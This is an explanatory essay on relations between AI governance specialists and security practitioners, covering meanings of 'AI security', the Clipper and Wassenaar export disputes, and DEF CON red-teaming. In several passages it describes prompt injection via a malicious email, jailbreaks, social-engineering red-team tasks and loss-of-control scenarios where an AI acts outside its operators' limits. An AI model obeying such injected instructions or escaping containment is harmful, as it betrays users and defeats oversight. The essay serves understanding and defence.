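# AI governance specialists and AI security practitioners: how they regard each other's work, and the case for working together

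## Who the two groups are and what each means by AI security

Specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) governance work on the laws, standards, company policies and institutions that direct how people build and use AI. Security practitioners protect computer systems against attackers, or find weaknesses in them by attacking with the owner's permission. The two groups now work on many of the same products, chiefly large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and the software agents that companies build from them. Both try to make those products less dangerous, but each often doubts that the other's work helps. Some of this doubt is about substance, but some arises because "AI security" has at least three meanings and speakers rarely say which one they mean.

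AI safety overlaps with both occupations. The term covers work to stop AI systems causing harm, including harm that no attacker intended. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces the field to worries that became prominent in the mid-2000s about hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence. Its central problem was alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A community of researchers, funders and online forums grew up around that problem, and many specialists in AI public policy belong to it or work for organisations it funds. But a compliance officer at a bank can work on AI governance for years without any contact with that community.

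### People who work on AI governance

Public policy specialists spend most of their time reading, giving briefings, and writing reports, testimony and draft policy. *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to the AI safety community, lists questions they work on, such as which tests a company should run before releasing a model, how governments should control the computing power needed for training, and what coalition could pass a given rule. They work for organisations such as think tanks like RAND, research nonprofits like the Centre for the Governance of AI, government bodies like the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the companies that make frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time).

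Success in AI governance can take years to show. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, began work on AI policy in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about the subject. Some later testified to Congress on export controls, and the centre's founding director became a technology and national security adviser to the president. Whether a policy did any good is much harder to establish than whether researchers had influence, and several experts told 80,000 Hours that a lot of AI governance research may turn out to be useless. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* warns applicants for government jobs that they may never learn whether a policy they helped to enact was beneficial.

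Governance staff inside companies instead work on compliance, which means showing that an organisation meets the rules and standards that apply to it. They assess the risks of proposed AI tools, question vendors, record who approved what, and arrange for a human to review certain decisions. In *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, the privacy consultant Teresa Troester-Falk says much of this is older privacy work with new acronyms. One of her examples shows where privacy experience is not enough. When a customer asks a company to delete her personal data, the privacy team knows how to find it in the databases. But if a vendor has already trained a model on the data, deletion may require retraining the model, and the team has to know enough to ask about this.

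The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024 about who does AI governance work. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) shows that primary responsibility lay with privacy in 22% of cases, legal and compliance in 22%, IT in 17% and security in 5%. The IAPP's focus on privacy specialists probably inflates the privacy figure, but the security share is small enough that most company governance programmes probably started without a security practitioner in charge. One of the report's measures of success is whether respondents feel confident of complying with the EU's AI Act (67% did where the privacy function led), but such confidence is not evidence that the systems cause less harm.

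### Security practitioners

Security is a much larger occupation than AI governance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* puts the number of these analysts in the United States at 192,900 in 2025, with median pay of $129,180 a year. Most work for computer companies, consulting firms, or business and financial companies. Much of their work would be familiar to governance staff. O*NET OnLine's *Information Security Analysts* lists tasks that include regulating access to files, documenting emergency procedures, training users, and talking to people who have broken security rules to prevent repeat violations.

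Other practitioners attack systems to find vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an attacker can use. In red teaming, they deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. When they find a weakness, they usually follow a flaw disclosure procedure, reporting it first to those who can fix it and later to the public. This work produces a list of vulnerabilities and, ideally, fixes. Red teams get quick feedback because they know whether they got in. Defenders have a harder time judging their own work, because a year without known breaches may mean that the defences held, that nobody attacked, or that a breach went unnoticed.

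A few practitioners specialise in AI. UNSW BusinessThink's *Harriet Farlow’s AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership* describes the career of one of them. Farlow worked in three cybersecurity teams at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, and became acting technical director of its AI Hub. In 2023 she founded Mileva Security Labs. She recalls that national security agencies already took AI security very seriously, while most of the private organisations she met at conferences in 2022 had never heard of it. Potential clients still tell her that Microsoft handles their security. This is her own account, and she sells AI security services, though she also admits that Mileva ran short of money and she had to let most of her staff go. One of the company's later contracts was to write an AI security policy for the Australian Bureau of Statistics,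 which is governance work.

Practitioners like her are scarce in the AI safety community. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* describes most of that community's leaders as knowing a lot about AI but having so little hands-on security experience that some do not realise when their ideas repeat existing cybersecurity work. The guide describes the people shaping AI governance in similar terms. It has a reason to stress the shortage, because it is meant to recruit people with a "security mindset", the trained habit of looking for ways a system could break.

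Some people already work between the two groups, in a field called technical governance. They audit models, write standards and advise officials on whether a proposed rule can work. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* gives an example of what happens without them. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips above a certain performance threshold. Within months Nvidia was legally selling Chinese customers a chip of the same underlying design, with one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. A security practitioner would have recognised the problem at once, because the rule was written as if chipmakers would not adapt to it.

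### Three meanings of "AI security"

Many practitioners use "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems themselves. Lin and colleagues define it as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. The standard example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), by the security engineer Eric Rescorla, describes a malicious email that causes an AI assistant to leak the user's other emails when it summarises the message. Ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote and can often repair, but a language model's behaviour on new input is unpredictable even to its designers. Current best practice is therefore to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do.

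"AI security" can also refer to using AI as a tool to attack or defend other software. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the general release of a model called Mythos, which had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and first let a small group of partners use it to repair software. 80,000 Hours reports that the Firefox team fixed more security bugs in its first month with Mythos than in the whole previous year.

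In policy circles, "AI security" often means protecting AI companies from theft. The usual worry is that someone will steal a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone with a copy can run the model. RAND has extended this concern to "algorithmic insights", the know-how behind a model. It has identified 44 ways an attacker might obtain them and set out five corresponding levels of protection. This meaning of AI security includes theft by spies and rival states, which raises the possibility of securitisation, where treating an issue as a matter of national security justifies unusual powers and secrecy.

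Protecting a model's weights from theft and protecting the model from hijacking are separate problems. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still sell an assistant that any stranger can hijack by email. Theft isn't a concern for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run, but an email can still hijack it. So when a policy specialist and a practitioner agree that AI security needs more money, they may want it spent on different problems.

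None of the three uses quite covers the case in which the AI system is the attacker. The AI safety community worries a good deal about this case, which it calls loss of control. It means that an AI system acts outside the limits set by its operators and they cannot promptly stop it. One defence is a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to confine whatever runs inside it. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver, who works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving but writes in her own name, picks out four neglected problems for security experts. Three are stolen or tampered models, misuse, and verifying what computing power is used for. The fourth is how to use the labour of AI systems that one does not trust. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has published a description of the AI security skill set that also includes containment and protection against AI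 that has malicious intent. That wording comes from version 2.0.0 of a federal framework, and NIST, the US standards agency, has since announced an updated entry. 80,000 Hours considers the large amount of ordinary security work that merely involves AI tools useful but "not our focus".

### Four differences between safety and security

Most attempts to distinguish "safety" from "security" start from intent. Lin and colleagues give the example of Alice sending Bob a message. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation and checks that the numbers match. This detects errors caused by noise, but an enemy can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To detect that, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Lin and colleagues call the checksum a safety measure and the keyed code a security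 measure.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest comparison, setting out four differences between safety and security. These two fields do not correspond exactly to governance specialists and security practitioners, since governance has to cover both, but the distinction explains many of the arguments between the two groups.

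One difference is that safety work tries to protect the world from the system, while security work tries to protect the system from hostile outsiders. Qi and colleagues apply this distinction to a dispute over jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its built-in refusals. Critics point out that a jailbroken chatbot's bomb-making advice is naive and impractical, so little harm follows. A security researcher can accept that and still count the jailbreak as a failure, because the system was supposed to refuse and an attacker stopped it from doing so. On this view, it makes sense to study jailbreaks now, while their consequences are moderate.

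The threat model also differs. Rescorla, writing for policymakers, explains that a threat model describes the attackers who might try to subvert a system, their capabilities and their objectives. Security work nearly always assumes such an attacker, while much safety work looks at design flaws, badly specified goals and unfamiliar conditions. This distinction matters for judging alignment training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Qi and colleagues argue that the training reduces accidental harm, in reply to sceptics who sometimes conclude that it is worthless because attackers get round it easily. They recommend scoring it separately against accidents and against attacks. Some users blur the line between the two by typing provocative things out of curiosity or by asking for something without knowing that it is forbidden.

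Safety and security work also differ in how they reason about failures. Accidents follow fairly stable patterns, so developers working on safety can collect examples and reduce the average loss. They choose the model θ that minimises E[L(θ, x)], the expected loss over requests x drawn from a fixed collection. Attackers choose their requests rather than drawing them from a fixed collection, so security work tries to minimise max L(θ, x), the loss on the worst request an attacker could choose. This standard is harsher, because a single successful attack can discredit a defence that handles every other request.

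Governance and liability are the last of the four. Aviation has separate rules, experts and budgets for maintenance standards and for passenger screening. US funding for AI research has been divided in a similar way. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while a defence research agency ran a programme on that work. A law that names only safety can therefore leave security out by accident. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk framework for medical devices, yet it had to issue guidance in 2014 to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on the point in 2022. Liability may also differ between safety and security. A US company that released a model with no safeguards could be liable for the harm that followed. If the company had followed best practice and a user got around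 its safeguards, a court might find that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. Qi and colleagues note that the law here is unsettled.

Translation adds to the difficulty because Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security. English-speaking regulators also confuse the two. In *For Policy's Sake* (2025), a lawyer who works in AI governance at a large European corporation complained that most policymakers the lawyer had met took alignment for "some sort of security ideal". The lawyer asked technical readers of a forum popular in the AI safety community how they would draw the boundary, but the replies dealt mainly with how to write a better forum post.

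### A fault that occurs once in a million requests

Qi and colleagues mention in passing that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times might happen every time for an attacker who controls its cause. Suppose a chatbot receives ten million requests a day and has two faults, which do the same amount of harm each time they occur. The first is set off by an odd string of characters, which appears by chance in one request in a million, or about ten times a day. The second affects one request in ten thousand, or about a thousand a day, and arises from random conditions in the servers that no user can influence.

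Governance staff who keep a risk register, a table that scores each risk by likelihood and impact, would rate the common fault a hundred times worse and ask for it to be repaired first. A security practitioner would ask who else could discover the odd string, because someone who has it can cause the failure on every request instead of one in a million. If that person sends 100,000 requests before anyone blocks them, all 100,000 fail, while total traffic rises by only one per cent.

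Let p be the chance that an attacker finds the string and uses it in this way on a given day. The rare fault then causes 10 + 100,000p failures on average, which is more than the common fault's thousand once p exceeds roughly one in a hundred. We can estimate the ten and the thousand from past accidents, but those accidents are almost no help in estimating p, which could jump to near certainty when somebody posts the string online. Both sides can therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still rank the faults differently, because they make different guesses about an attacker who may not exist yet.

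The right order also depends on the type of harm. If the fault only makes the chatbot swear at the person who typed the string, 100,000 deliberate failures do very little harm, and the risk register's order is right. If each failure exposes another customer's medical records, the practitioner's order is right. If one failure could kill people, ten accidents a day is already intolerable, and a policy specialist concerned with catastrophes would want the rare fault repaired at once, even without an attacker.

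The two groups also disagree about the repair. Suppose engineers make the odd string ten times less likely to appear in ordinary use, perhaps by changing how the chatbot formats pasted text. Accidents from the rare fault fall from ten a day to one, and its score in the risk register improves, but an attacker who types the string by hand still succeeds every time.

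## Separate beginnings and earlier disputes over technology policy, up to 2022

Security practitioners were arguing with governments about technology rules long before anyone specialised in AI governance. In the 1990s they argued over police access to encrypted messages. Another dispute began in 2013, when 41 countries agreed to control the export of hacking tools. Critics of the export rules cited the encryption dispute as a warning. In both disputes, practitioners found faults that officials had missed.

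### Government access to encryption

In the early 1990s US law treated encryption products as munitions, so American companies could sell strong encryption at home but needed a State Department licence to export it. In April 1993 the government offered to let companies export strong encryption if it held a spare key, an arrangement called key escrow. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), traces the scheme to a device for encrypting telephone calls that his employer, AT&T, announced in 1992. Officials worried that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip. AT&T agreed to use the chip, and in return the government promised to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each.

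Two Clipper devices encrypted each call with an 80-bit key. Before the encrypted conversation could begin, they exchanged a 128-bit block containing the sending chip's 32-bit serial number, the call's key (encrypted with a second key unique to that chip) and a 16-bit checksum. Police who tapped the line would read the serial number and take it to two escrow agencies, each of which held one share of the chip's unique key. With both shares, they could recover the call's key and decrypt the call. To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid one.

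Blaze asked how the receiving chip could check whether a block was valid. It didn't have the other chip's serial number or unique key, so it could verify only the checksum, which had just 65,536 possible values. Someone could therefore try random blocks on their own chip until one passed, after roughly 65,000 attempts, and send that one. The call would go through, encrypted with the NSA's strong cipher, but the police would find nothing usable in the block.

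The NSA had given Blaze the test hardware and agreed that he could publish his results. When he sent the agency his draft in April 1994, he recalls, its staff were good-natured about it. After the story reached the front page of the New York Times, NIST (1994) replied that nothing in his paper undermined the devices' security and privacy. This was true, but Blaze had shown that a criminal could keep the police from listening to a Clipper call, not that a stranger could listen to one. Police access was the reason for building the chip. Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist chosen by the government to help evaluate Clipper, thought the flaw was worth knowing about but did not think it undermined the scheme.

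The government later revived the idea as "key recovery". In 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, published an assessment, which they revised a year later. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third Party Encryption* that the main risks came from what governments were asking for, whatever design engineers chose. A business can back up its own keys in a bank's safe deposit box, but police wanted access to everyone's messages at any hour, within minutes or so, and without the user's knowledge. That required a network linking many police agencies to large stores of keys, and anyone who broke into it, or bribed the right employee, could read other people's messages. Blaze told reporters that such systems were "extraordinarily hard" to design, build and operate safely (Nextgov, *Experts pan administration's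 key-recovery infrastructure*, 1997).

Critics pointed out that companies were already developing key recovery products. Abelson and colleagues answered that many of these products served narrow uses. They added that recovering a key for someone with permission was easy, but keeping it from everyone else was much harder, and the government's specifications for export approval did not address that problem. They declined to say whether the benefits to the police outweighed the costs, which they considered a question for policymakers and the market.

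By the end of the decade the government had given up on key escrow and relaxed the export rules. The cryptographers' advice was probably only part of the reason. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even with a better checksum, because software was making encryption almost free while Clipper needed a special chip. Officials had technical advice, since the NSA's own cryptographers designed the system, but they announced it before outsiders had tried to break it.

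The harm the police had predicted was also slow to appear. Blaze cites an official count of 3,194 legal wiretaps in 2010. Investigators encountered encryption in six of them, and it never prevented them from recovering evidence. He thinks they had learned to get the unencrypted text from a computer at one end of the conversation. But the count leaves out any wiretap that police didn't attempt because they expected encryption to defeat it, and it predates the messaging apps that now encrypt everything by default.

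### Export controls on "intrusion software"

The Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software bought from Western companies. Campaigners pressed the British government to restrict such sales. As Hinck recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018), Britain and France took the matter to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement under which member countries license exports of weapons and of civilian technology with military uses. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to their control lists. Companies can still sell listed items abroad if they get a government licence.

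The definition covered software designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections that also either extracted or altered data, or changed a program's normal path of execution so that the program ran instructions from outside. The controls applied to products that generate, deliver or communicate with this software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the software itself. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, inferred that the drafters chose this indirect approach so that researchers could keep exchanging malware samples. The drafters had evidently considered researchers but misjudged how they work.

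Changing a program's path of execution is routine in software engineering. Companies do it with Detours, a Microsoft library, to patch or monitor software. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself in the same way. The controls also covered tools that researchers were building to write attacks automatically and learn which flaws most need fixing. Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling software that secretly sends data out of a computer, since nobody can spy on a machine without receiving data from it. But practitioners evidently find it hard to write a definition too, since this one needed three exceptions and several subsections arguing that it would not catch shopping sites, web advertising or phone apps.

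The 2013 wording did reach some of the companies it was aimed at. The Internet Governance Project reported that VUPEN, a French seller of exploits (working attacks on software flaws), accepted that the restrictions applied to its products and announced that it would stop serving certain countries.

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that went further than the international text. According to Hinck, companies would have needed licences to export commercial tools for testing a network's defences, and researchers might have needed one to send an exploit abroad or share it with a foreign national. The proposal drew almost 300 public comments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the department's official history of the episode. Many commenters complained that the definitions covered far more than intended, that licensing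 would burden legitimate business, and that the control on development technology could cripple research.

The department withdrew the proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. From June 2016 two practitioners, Katie Moussouris and Iain Mulholland, took part as technical experts. The first attempt failed that December. "This year's #Wassenaar outcomes were a bummer," Moussouris wrote, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*.

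In December 2017, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to three changes. They limited the controls on software and equipment to products for the "command and control" of intrusion software, where the old text had covered anything designed to communicate with it. They exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and they excluded ordinary software updates. Before the exemption, Moussouris wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, defenders fighting a worm such as WannaCry, which spread worldwide in 2017, could have had to wait days or weeks for a licence to share their analysis across a border. The White House cybersecurity coordinator, Rob Joyce, thanked industry and the research community in a statement to CyberScoop.

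The United States issued its own rule only in October 2021. It allows most exports without a licence, subject to restrictions on certain countries and governments, unless the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the product on a system without its owner's permission. That condition is closer to what campaigners had originally objected to, because Detours and a dictator's spyware may use the same technique, but the spyware runs without the computer owner's consent.

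Diplomats probably needed help from someone who had done incident response to write an exemption for it. But expertise alone was not enough, because experts had attended the failed talks in 2016 too. By 2017, lawmakers from both parties had also pressed the new administration to keep trying. Hinck doubted that even the amended text protected legitimate tools unrelated to disclosure or incident response.

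There is also surprisingly little evidence of the damage that practitioners predicted. Moussouris notes that every member except the United States had already put the 2013 controls into its national rules. If the wording was as harmful as critics believed, there should have been cases in Europe of researchers abandoning work or defenders facing delays. The critics argued mainly from what the text would allow licensing officials to do. In 2016, Erka Koivunen of F-Secure, a Finnish security company, was still warning SecurityWeek of a "potential unintended consequence".

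### AI governance turns to security

In February 2017, while the Wassenaar talks were still going on, a workshop in Oxford brought together experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) followed a year later. Its 26 authors included two employees of the security company Endgame, one from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group that had opposed the US export rule), and Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. According to the report, workshop participants worried that policymakers who do not understand a technology may write bad rules for it, while researchers avoid the subject for fear of damaging their field's reputation and inviting premature regulation, with each problem making the other worse. Wassenaar fits only the first half of this worry, since practitioners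 there sent hundreds of comments once there was a US proposal.

Brundage and colleagues recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that AI researchers take possible misuse seriously, that both borrow methods from computer security, and that more kinds of expert join the discussion. They considered red teaming clearly worth adopting. They also asked whether AI developers needed a confidential way to receive reports of flaws, and whether researchers should sometimes delay publication, as people who find software flaws do while the maker prepares a fix. The comparison with software security is weaker for delayed publication. Publishing the details of a software flaw does little harm once users have installed the fix, but nobody can issue a patch against a new method of imitating voices, so it is unclear when the delay should end.

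The report was exploratory, and Brundage and colleagues phrased most of its proposals as questions. They covered only deliberate misuse and left unintended harm to the separate literature on AI safety. So even a report meant to bring new experts into the discussion treated accidents and attacks separately.

The AI safety community soon found that it needed to hire security practitioners as well as learn from them. In June 2019, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, posted an appeal titled *Information security careers for GCR (global catastrophic risk) reduction* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. They expected states and other attackers to try to steal the work of leading AI projects. A thief might use that work carelessly. The fear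 of theft could also speed up a race between projects, because a leading company can spend months on safety checks only if it is confident that nobody will steal its system in the meantime.

Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018 and still had not found one. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures elsewhere, running large teams on work that their peers understood. The job was an odd one, advising several small organisations on unusual threats, and the people hiring knew too little about security to judge applicants well. Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that demand was then between 3 and 15 such people and would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years. They suggested that people who already worried about catastrophic risks should train in security.

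Some readers had doubts about this. One had hired security consultants without unusual difficulty and asked why this job was different. The reply was that it needed someone who could think through unfamiliar threats, possibly including attacks by states, and that the few consultants Open Philanthropy had tried had not met its needs. Elsewhere in the discussion, the authors said that experienced experts who readily adapted standard security thinking to such threats had been hard to find. Another reader thought it might be easier to persuade established practitioners to care about catastrophic risks, but reported that many practitioners in the reader's own circle considered the community's concerns mistaken, even though they worried that surveillance could lead to a lasting totalitarian state. A third complained that the form for interested security experts required a Google account, which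 privacy-minded applicants might refuse to use.

In May 2022 Jeffrey Ladish, from Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, took up the argument on the same forum, explaining why AI companies are hard to defend. OpenAI's 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3 had 31 authors, and each developer on such a project has a laptop and some access to the model. The system also depends on a lot of software written by others, including a Linux kernel of over 20 million lines. Ladish and Heim warned that governance researchers might become targets too, if spies thought they had inside knowledge of systems under development. One reader doubted that any company could stop a determined state from stealing its source code. The reply was that this was an untested hypothesis, worth testing because many plans for safe AI depend on it. The career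 advice took longer to catch on. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) appeared almost four years after Zabel and Muehlhauser's appeal.

Public funding followed the same division between accidents and attacks. Qi and colleagues contrast two US programmes. The National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems excluded work on adversaries, while the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded such work through Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). The exclusion may just have been a sensible way to avoid funding the same research twice, but a team studying a fault that could arise by accident or through an attack would have had to split its problem between the two agencies. NIST also separated the subjects in its framework for managing AI risk, advising developers to draw on fields such as transport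 and healthcare for safety and on its own cybersecurity framework for security. Researchers disagreed about which field contained the other. Some AI safety researchers listed many security problems as part of safety, while at least one writer on security treated safety as part of AI security.

### "Security mindset" and the demand for a working exploit

Writers on AI risk had meanwhile borrowed an idea from security. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known of them, used the phrase "security mindset" in two dialogues about designing systems that must withstand strong pressure. An engineer who blocks every attack that comes to mind is still exposed to the ones that don't. A skilled attacker will search for those, and a capable AI system pursuing a goal might come upon them as well. The engineer should therefore remove whole classes of weakness, even without knowing how anyone would exploit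 them. As an example of failing to apply the security mindset, Ladish and Heim described someone who suspects that a code-writing model is dangerous, runs it in a Docker container (a common way of isolating software) and decides that this is sufficient.

In 2023 a user called lc objected on LessWrong, a forum popular in the AI safety community, that these writers had left out a second habit of working security. The post was called *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*. "POC" stands for proof of concept, a working demonstration of an attack, and "GTFO" means that anyone without one should go away. ("Wordcelism" is slang for relying too much on verbal argument.) lc argued that people who predict failures get too much credit. Others remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest, and security researchers earn more when companies are frightened. Beginners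 also invent attacks that sound convincing to an average engineer but fail in practice because the defenders have already thought of them. According to lc, the profession therefore gives status only to people who have made an attack work, at least against a toy program.

lc illustrated this with an imaginary conversation in the 1980s. A partygoer warns the programmer of fingerd, a real network service of the time, that the C programming language lets outsiders corrupt a computer's memory. Neither of them knows exactly how this would happen, so they agree on a defence against an attack that doesn't work. In a second version the programmer demands a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks on it and discovers that the original idea was wrong and the truth is worse. A password longer than the 64 bytes set aside for it can overwrite the address to which the program will return, and so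 make it run the attacker's own instructions. They can now choose a defence against a real attack.

The example supports lc's main point, since the demonstration improved the defence, but it also shows the limits of the rule. The partygoer was right that C was dangerous before proving anything, and a programmer who ignored the warning for lack of proof would have been wrong. lc concedes that the internet goes down even in the second version, because a cleverer attacker gets around the new defence. Yudkowsky's advice to remove the whole class of weakness would have worked better here, and lc criticises the first pair for not doing so.

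Others on the forum thought people were confusing two kinds of claim. If someone says your program has a particular flaw, you can reasonably ask to see it exploited. But a critic doesn't need an exploit to doubt your claim that the program almost certainly has no serious flaws, because so many people have said this before and been wrong. A sceptic answered that this doubt rests on decades of broken software, and that advanced AI has no comparable record. Track records also came up in discussion of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and treats certain crashes as security flaws without waiting for anyone to exploit them. In reply, lc said attackers had already turned thousands of similar crashes into working attacks. So practitioners sometimes act without a demonstration, usually when they have seen many similar cases.

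But they have also acted on very little practical evidence. Cryptographers were holding a conference on defences against quantum computers by 2006, when, as one commenter pointed out, the best demonstration was a quantum computer that had factored 15 into 3 and 5. They had a mathematical proof that a large enough machine would break common forms of encryption, and replacing encryption everywhere takes so many years that waiting for a machine that could break real messages would have meant starting too late.

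Defenders of the AI risk writers similarly argued that nobody had yet built an AI system capable of permanently escaping human control, and that a convincing demonstration might itself be the disaster. lc accepted that researchers could not be expected to produce the full-scale failure, and asked for smaller ones. Researchers could look for misbehaviour in commercial products, or train a small model with ordinary tools and show that it had acquired a goal its makers did not intend. One commenter objected that small models might be incapable of the failures in question, and estimated that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide had access to systems advanced enough to be worth testing.

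Any demonstration that is safe to run will differ from the feared event, for example in the model's ability or its access to the outside world, so a sceptic can always object that the result doesn't carry over. But someone who dismisses every small experiment that fails to show the problem has made the claim that the danger is real impossible to test. Researchers could avoid some of these disputes by saying in advance what a small experiment should show if they are right, and how much less worried they would be if it didn't.

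Practitioners did not fully meet lc's standard in the Wassenaar dispute either. Bratus and colleagues gave the legal equivalent of a working exploit by showing that the official definition covered Detours and BlackICE. But they had no similar demonstration that the controls would stop researchers from doing their work, and they still asked governments to change the text before the damage occurred.

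## Red teaming and flaw reporting, 2023 to 2025

A tester who gets a chatbot to misbehave has a transcript of it, which comes close to the demonstrated exploit that security practitioners like to see. This may help explain why AI companies and governments took up red teaming so quickly. The US military had used the name since the 1960s for teams that played the Soviet side in simulations, and security practitioners borrowed it for authorised attacks on computer networks. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the term eight times and told federal agencies to write guidelines so that developers could use red teaming to assess whether their models were safe, secure and trustworthy.

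Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that the order did not specify which risks a red team should look for, who should be on the team, or what should happen to its findings.

### The public exercise at DEF CON

Two months before the order, the White House helped host a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Writing for the White House science office in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) described it as the first public event of its kind and as part of the administration's effort to protect Americans from harm and discrimination. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI built the eight models. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested them, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

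Contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, describe one task in which the model played a company's systems administrator and the contestant, playing an employee, had to talk it into granting administrator rights. In another, contestants had to get the model to claim a qualification, such as a therapist's licence. The organisers linked the tasks to principles in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so the contest was partly a test of government policy. The administrator task looks like a security test, but its rules forbade prompt injection, which a real attacker would surely try.

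OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' summary of the results. The most successful methods were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Contestants asked for a story or a role play, or wrote as if they were an authority on the subject, and the model went along with them even when the contestants were wrong. The organisers concluded that users, who often volunteer their opinions and personal details, may unintentionally steer a model towards a false answer. When a user sent aggressive messages, the models mostly matched the user's tone without escalating, and in a few cases they calmed the exchange.

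The organisers acknowledged limits in the data. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied a model plus extra filters, and the conversations were not labelled by company. Researchers could use the data to study how language models behave in general, but not to help customers choose between products.

### A security term with a new meaning

Some observers did not consider the contest red teaming. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that a red team in cybersecurity tries to break into a system as a real attacker would. Typing provocative requests into a chatbot is closer to stress testing, and it leaves out much of what practitioners would want to test, such as whether someone could steal the model or tamper with its training data. When CSET's researchers returned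 to DEF CON a year later for *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), they found that people in AI now generally used the term to mean prompting, while most attendees with a security background still took it to mean breaking into networks.

The disagreement over what "red teaming" means matters because people rely on the term. A regulator who reads that a company has "red-teamed" its model may assume that somebody also tried to break into the servers. Sven Cattell, who runs DEF CON's AI Village, complained in a 2024 talk listed by tl;dr sec that some of the new red teamers were really doing "brand safety work", making it harder to get a model to say embarrassing things.

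Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security company Trail of Bits, had given a broader warning before the contest in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023). She argued that AI developers were borrowing terms from security and safety engineering without the procedures that give those terms their meaning, which could create a false sense of safety. Among other things, she criticized treating alignment as safety. To an engineer, "the system does what we intend" is a requirement, and a system that meets its requirements can still hurt people. For example, a self-driving car that reaches its destination as intended still needs a separate rule against hitting anything on the way.

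Khlaaf proposed that AI developers copy another practice from self-driving cars and define the conditions in which a system should work properly. For a car, these might be certain roads, speeds and weather. An assessor can then list what could go wrong within those limits and notice when the car leaves them. Companies sell general-purpose chatbots without such limits, and Khlaaf thought this made it practically impossible to assess their risks. A hospital that uses a chatbot only to summarise discharge notes could at least begin to assess the risks of that use.

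### Tests without a threat model or a repair process

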